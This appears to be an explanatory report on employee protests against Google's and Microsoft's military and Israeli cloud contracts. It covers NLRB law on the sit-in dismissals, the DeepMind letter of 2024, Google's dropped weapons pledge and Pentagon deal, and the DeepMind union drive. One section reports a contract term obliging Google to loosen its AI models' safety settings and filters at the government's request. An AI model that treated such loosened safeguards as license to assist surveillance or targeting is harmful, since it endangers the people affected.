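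In *Quietflex*, workers lost protection by staying in their employer's car park until a sheriff's deputy told them to leave, according to OnLabor's *The NLRB Can Do Better When It Comes to Protecting Work Stoppages*. But the NLRB protected six Walmart workers who protested inside a store about a supervisor, calling their stoppage "relatively small, brief, peaceful and confined" (JD Supra). It also protected 77 hotel workers who stopped work on site, and a federal court upheld that decision in 2015 (Justia, *Fortuna Enterprises v. NLRB, No. 14-1099 (D.C. Cir. 2015)*).

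The Google sit-ins look more like *Quietflex* than the Walmart protest. They were peaceful, but they lasted nearly ten hours, took over an executive's office and ended only when police removed people Google had told to leave. The protesters could argue that ordinary channels had failed because no executive had responded to them. Google could point out that it had let them speak at meetings and hand out leaflets. The nine people police arrested would probably lose on this point even if the law covered the subject of their protest.

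This reasoning does not apply to employees who left when asked or who only stood nearby. Interrupting an event does not always remove an employee's protection, either. In *Service Employees International Union*, an NLRB lawyer concluded that employees kept their protection after their protest delayed a speech by their employer's president for ten minutes (Sophir, 2017). The engineer whom Google dismissed in March 2024 might therefore have overcome an objection to the method of protest, but would have had trouble showing that a shout about genocide concerned working conditions.

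Dismissed employees who took no part in the protest might have a stronger claim. Under *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims*, a 1964 Supreme Court decision, an employer breaks the law if it dismisses someone for alleged misconduct during protected activity and the person did not commit it, even if the employer honestly believed they had. This helps only if the activity was protected, so for everyone except those who refused to leave, the case depends mostly on what the protest was for.

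### The 2019 dismissals

An earlier dispute at Google could have tested how far the law protects employees who object to a customer. In November 2019 the company dismissed four employees who had been organising and protesting. Brightmine's *NLRB Files Complaint Against Google for Illegally Spying On, Firing Employees* (2020) reports that they had objected to Google's work for US Customs and Border Protection, but also to its treatment of contract workers and its hiring of an anti-union consultancy. Google told Fortune (2019) that it had dismissed them for repeated breaches of its data security policies, including "systematically accessing and disseminating other employees' materials and work". Soon afterwards it dismissed a fifth employee, Kathryn Spiers, who had created a pop-up notice reminding colleagues of their right to organise. Google said she had misused access to internal tools.

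In December 2020 the NLRB issued a complaint over the dismissals of Spiers and Laurence Berland, one of the original four. Like an indictment, a complaint means that the agency's prosecutors have investigated and think the employer broke the law, but a judge still has to hear the case. Berland said the complaint made clear that workers "have the right to speak to issues of ethical business", as Connecticut Public (2020) reported. That was too hopeful, because no judge had yet ruled and the employees had also protested about matters that the law plainly covers, such as the right to organise.

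Hearings began in 2021 but stopped during a dispute over whether the NLRB could make Kent Walker, then Google's legal chief, testify. Dave and Love reported that the workers settled privately in March 2022 and the judge dismissed the case. Their lawyer said they were emotionally exhausted. Masmoudi (2022) reported in *Today’s News & Commentary* that Spiers complained that "Google can fire whoever they want" if it is willing to fight in court. The settlement was undisclosed, so it left no precedent for the Nimbus protesters to use.

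### The memo on Microsoft

NLRB lawyers addressed the question more directly in a case about Microsoft. In May 2024, No Tech for Apartheid and a group of Microsoft employees launched a sister campaign, No Azure for Apartheid. In its petition, the campaign called on Microsoft to stop selling Azure to Israel's government. It also wanted the company to keep Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff and their allies safe, by safeguarding their freedom to speak up for Palestinians and raise money on company systems.

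That October, organisers invited all employees to a walkout, vigil, speaker series and fundraiser at the headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Security staff told them to use public property nearby, because an outside organisation was sponsoring the event, Microsoft had not authorised it, and the organisers had advertised it to non-employees. They held it on the campus anyway, with loudspeakers and a large crowd, and Microsoft dismissed two of the organisers. One of them, Hossam Nasr, told In These Times (*AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*) that the phone call dismissing him came the next day.

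In a memo dated 10 July 2026, the NLRB's Division of Advice concluded that the dismissals were lawful. Its lawyers based this, in NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), on the event's objectives, which they found were to make Microsoft cut ties with Israel, raise awareness of Gaza and raise money for humanitarian relief. The invitation linked to a campaign toolkit, which linked to the petition with its demand about employee safety. The lawyers thought one demand in a months-old document, two clicks from the invitation, was not enough to make working conditions an objective of the protest.

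The employees also argued that the Israeli contracts could hurt Microsoft's reputation, then its profits and finally their own pay. The lawyers rejected this argument as too remote, and they seem right, since the same reasoning would protect any criticism of any business decision. The lawyers also found no sign that Microsoft had used the event as a pretext, because it had not punished anyone for launching the campaign or distributing the petition.

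Employers welcomed the memo after its release at the end of August. Redmond (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said it helped draw a "more predictable line" between advocacy about the workplace and political activism.

An advice memo has less legal force than a ruling. The Division of Advice works for the NLRB's General Counsel, who acts as the agency's prosecutor, and it tells regional offices how to handle particular charges. It told the Seattle office to dismiss this one unless the employees withdrew it. They could appeal only within the General Counsel's office, so for them the memo was close to final. It does not bind the courts or the Board members who decide cases, but it indicates how the General Counsel is likely to treat similar charges (Decker, 2026, *September 4, 2026*). The memo also leaves open when an occupation loses protection, because the lawyers had already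 found the purpose unprotected and did not need to weigh the *Quietflex* factors.

### The charges against Google

Dismissed Google workers filed a charge with the NLRB in New York on 29 April 2024. According to Claims Journal, they alleged that Google had retaliated against them for "participation (or perceived participation)" in a peaceful protest. They said the protest had been explicitly about their own working conditions. The phrase "perceived participation" covers the workers who said they had not joined the protest.

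The NLRB docket for *Google, LLC* (2024) still listed the case as open in May 2026, with no entry after the charge. The docket does not mention Nimbus, but the employer, the date and the allegation match. No ruling on the case is public.

The Microsoft memo does not decide this charge, and the Google workers may have better evidence that they were also protesting working conditions. But the law has become less favorable to them while they waited. In September 2026 the NLRB restored a test that makes it easier for employers to defend dismissals for abusive conduct during protected activity, according to Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* (2026). This could matter because Google cited its harassment policy. The charge can reach a judge only if the General Counsel's office issues a complaint, and the current General Counsel, Crystal Carey,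 wants the Board to overturn *Home Depot*, the decision that would help the workers most.

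## What did Google DeepMind staff ask for in 2024, and what answer did they get?

In May 2024, a month after the sit-ins at Google's American offices, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking its leaders to stop militaries from using the lab's technology. An executive answered them at a staff meeting in June, but Google did not do what they asked. Google has since withdrawn the weapons pledge the signers relied on, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose.

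### The promise of 2014

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. According to TIME, DeepMind's leaders got Google to promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. Google has not published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise was legally binding, or for how long.

DeepMind's leaders hoped that an independent ethics board would govern the uses of their technology. The board met once, and Google soon replaced it with the AI Principles, company-wide rules it drew up after the Maven protests. These were weaker than the 2014 promise, which, as TIME describes it, covered every military use. The AI Principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and left Google to judge its own compliance.

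DeepMind was also losing its independence. For years it had operated at some distance from Google's headquarters in California. Its leaders tried and failed to gain more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other AI research team. The merged division builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Google Cloud sells products containing DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces, including Israel's Defence Ministry. One DeepMind employee told TIME in April 2024 that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

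Staff who joined before 2018 therefore had much the same complaint as Microsoft's HoloLens engineers, who had finished their work before the company adapted it for soldiers. People who joined later could read the AI Principles before joining, but those still contained the pledge on weapons.

### The letter of 16 May 2024

The signers made up about 5 per cent of DeepMind's staff, compared with the 0.2 per cent of Microsoft employees who reportedly signed the letter against the Army headset. The DeepMind signers were also harder to replace, since few people have their skills.

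They wrote that they were concerned by "recent reports of Google's contracts with military organizations". They named no armed force and stressed that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", but they linked to TIME's report on Google's draft contract with the Israeli Defence Ministry and to articles alleging that Israel's military used AI for mass surveillance and to choose targets in Gaza. Concern about Israel evidently prompted the letter, although the rule the signers wanted would also have excluded the American and British armed forces. Leaving Gaza out may have allowed colleagues who disagreed about the war to sign the letter. It also set the letter apart from the sit-ins for which Google had fired people a few weeks earlier.

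The signers asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate reports that armed forces and weapons makers were Google Cloud customers, end military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and create a governance body to prevent such access in future. Google could hardly have cut off the Israeli military, because the Nimbus contract forbids it from denying services to particular government bodies. No similar restriction seems to have prevented it from investigating or creating the governance body.

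### Did the contracts break the AI Principles?

The signers said that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against the AI Principles, but this reads the text too broadly. Google had ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause injury, and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Both clauses depend on what a technology is for. A shop and an army can rent the same image-recognition tool, and causing injury is not its principal purpose in either case. When Google published the principles in 2018, Pichai also said that the company would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

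The word "implementation" is more awkward for Google. An army that built a targeting system from general-purpose tools would be implementing them to cause injury, although Google could reply that the customer, not Google, had done this. In the principles, Google also promised to consider how closely it was involved, and distinguished between providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer and developing custom ones. Under the draft contract of March 2024, Google would have charged the Israeli ministry for helping several units use Google's cloud. That looks like integration, but the draft does not show what the units wanted the cloud for.

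The signers probably had a stronger case on surveillance. Google had promised not to build technology for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and an agency can easily use face detection and object tracking for that. The signers pointed out that Google, in its standard statement on Nimbus, did not deny that its technology enabled such surveillance. But Google never defined those norms in its principles. Its promise to avoid "overall harm" did not help the signers much either, because the company could still proceed if it concluded "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Google made that judgement itself, so outsiders could hardly prove a breach.

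The signers did not show that the contracts broke the AI Principles, and no public evidence has shown it since. Whether the contracts did so depends on how the customers used the service, so the signers were right to ask for an investigation. Their complaint is stronger if the contracts are judged by the 2014 promise, which made no exception for general-purpose tools.

### The answer in June

When staff raised the letter at a meeting in June 2024, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, according to notes that TIME reviewed. She added that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its cloud customers. She also said she was proud of Google's record on responsible AI and had joined and stayed because of it.

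Her assurance about weapons covered what DeepMind itself designs and deploys, but the signers were asking what Google Cloud's customers do with DeepMind's technology. The acceptable use policy does apply to customers and prohibits "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury". An army at war could hardly comply with a literal reading of that rule. But Google can see little of what governments run on its cloud, and Israel had adjusted the terms of its contract. One signer said Google's statement on Nimbus was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

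In August 2024, four people told TIME that Google had met none of the three requests. One of them said staff had received "no meaningful response from leadership". Google has not since announced the kind of investigation they wanted.

### The end of the weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance from the AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, and another Google executive defended the change. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. The JC's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel* also mentions Hassabis's view that companies in democratic countries should cooperate.

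The revised principles still refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, but they no longer rule out any category of product. Ibrahim's assurance on weapons therefore lost its written basis within eight months. Employees could still object to a military contract on moral grounds, but it was now much harder to argue that the contract broke Google's own rules.

The argument about democracies is serious and resembles Nadella's defence of the Army headset. If authoritarian states put advanced AI into their armed forces, an elected government has good reason to want it too. This explains why Google might sell to the Pentagon, but not why it had to give up every fixed limit on what it sells. A company can work with a democracy's army and still refuse to build particular weapons.

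### The Pentagon agreement

By 2026 Google had returned to defence work. The Next Web reports that it had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, the successor to JEDI, and had supplied Gemini to 3 million Pentagon personnel. The Pentagon was also pressing AI companies to offer their models, without their usual restrictions, on classified networks, which it uses for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. When Anthropic, a rival AI company, refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

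More than 100 Google employees urged Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to reject any military deal that allowed domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. A DeepMind researcher told the publication that senior managers had repeatedly said Google would not give in. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's separate effort, over months, to get senior and respected people inside and outside the company to speak out against a deal. Nearly all of them declined.

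On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". Quartz reported in *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) that their concerns included lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

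Google signed the agreement the same day, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract*. Employees learned of it from news stories they passed around in group chats, Transformer reported. The number of signatures later rose to about 1,000, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

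The Information, a technology news site, published parts of the agreement, though Reuters could not verify them at the time. According to The Jerusalem Post, they allow the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

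Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks a lawful use the government wants. He thought OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon contained a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, although OpenAI has published only a small part of the agreement. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called Google's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Based on the published wording, he appears to be right that the Pentagon has promised very little.

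### The case for the agreement

Kent Walker told staff in a memo the next day that Google had "proudly" worked with defence departments and would continue to. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson called access to the company's commercial models on industry-standard terms "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The spokesperson added that Google still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

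The Pentagon does not want a supplier's warnings about unreliable AI to limit what it can do. This position rests on the principle of civilian control that Brad Smith appealed to in 2018, under which the law, not a supplier, sets the military's limits. A supplier with a veto could also use it during an operation.

The principle is only as effective as the law. American authorities may buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. Legal experts told Nolan that this is lawful and amounts in practice to mass surveillance of Americans. In such a case, Google's stated limit conflicts with the "any lawful" clause, and Google has no power to enforce the limit.

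Google also had commercial reasons to sign. It had seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would still have had AI if Google had refused. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan conceded that today's language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone. He was more worried about the precedent, because companies may find it hard to tighten such terms once their models are more capable.

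### From letters to a union

The change to the AI Principles led some DeepMind staff to try to unionise. According to The JC, hundreds sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU) in 2025, and employees involved told the Financial Times that reports about Israel had also caused "disquiet".

In May 2026 the CWU announced that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. Recognition would oblige Google to bargain with the CWU and a second union, Unite, on behalf of about 1,000 staff at the London office. Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionize" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Both statements are accurate, because only union members had voted. Without the number of members, the 98 per cent figure is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff want.

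The members wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the old pledge on weapons and surveillance, and create an independent ethics body. They also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds, a right the 2024 letter had not mentioned. Some were considering "research strikes", in which staff would withhold work expected to improve products such as Gemini.

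One employee told Computer Weekly that DeepMind's leaders had repeatedly said Israel used the lab's work only for administration (*Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*). The employee argued that even administrative use made genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Israel rejects the accusation of genocide. For anyone who accepts the employee's argument, the contract would be unjustified even if the investigation that the 2024 signers wanted found purely administrative use.

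Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that on 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. The talks produced no agreement. A CWU official said managers had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had "acted in good faith from the outset". On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, gives no date for the vote.

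Google had still not recognised a union at DeepMind in early December 2026. In November it agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The agreement does not give Prospect the right to bargain for the members it recruits.

The DeepMind unions expect a ballot soon. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account based on interviews with organisers, reports that they would need a simple majority of the votes cast and would then represent about 1,200 people. Google argues that it would have to negotiate only over matters such as hours and holidays, not over which contracts it accepts. It seems to be right about the legal minimum, because when the committee imposes recognition, British law requires an employer to bargain only over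 pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. Winning the ballot would therefore not force Google to discuss the Pentagon contract, and the unions would have to rely on how much Google wants to keep its researchers.

### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who supported the union, decided not to wait for a ballot. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently with AI, and told Breese she knew "nothing" about Nimbus at the time. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She said the company deleted articles she had shared on internal channels if they contained the word "genocide", citing a ban on aggressive language.

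Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working when the Pentagon agreement became public, and resigned on 20 October 2026. She wrote in her farewell letter that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society" (quoted in Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

She also made public a clause in her employment contract that barred her for life from criticising DeepMind. Other researchers protested, warning that the clause could silence people who knew of dangers from AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). British law voids contract terms that prevent workers from making legally protected disclosures, such as reports of a crime, but it is less clear that this would cover someone who simply thinks a customer is immoral.

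In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, Breese reported. Google also said it would ease the terms for new employees. The clause remained in the contracts of existing and former staff, and later managers could go back on the assurance. By 1 December Google was considering amending those contracts as well, according to Steinhorn.
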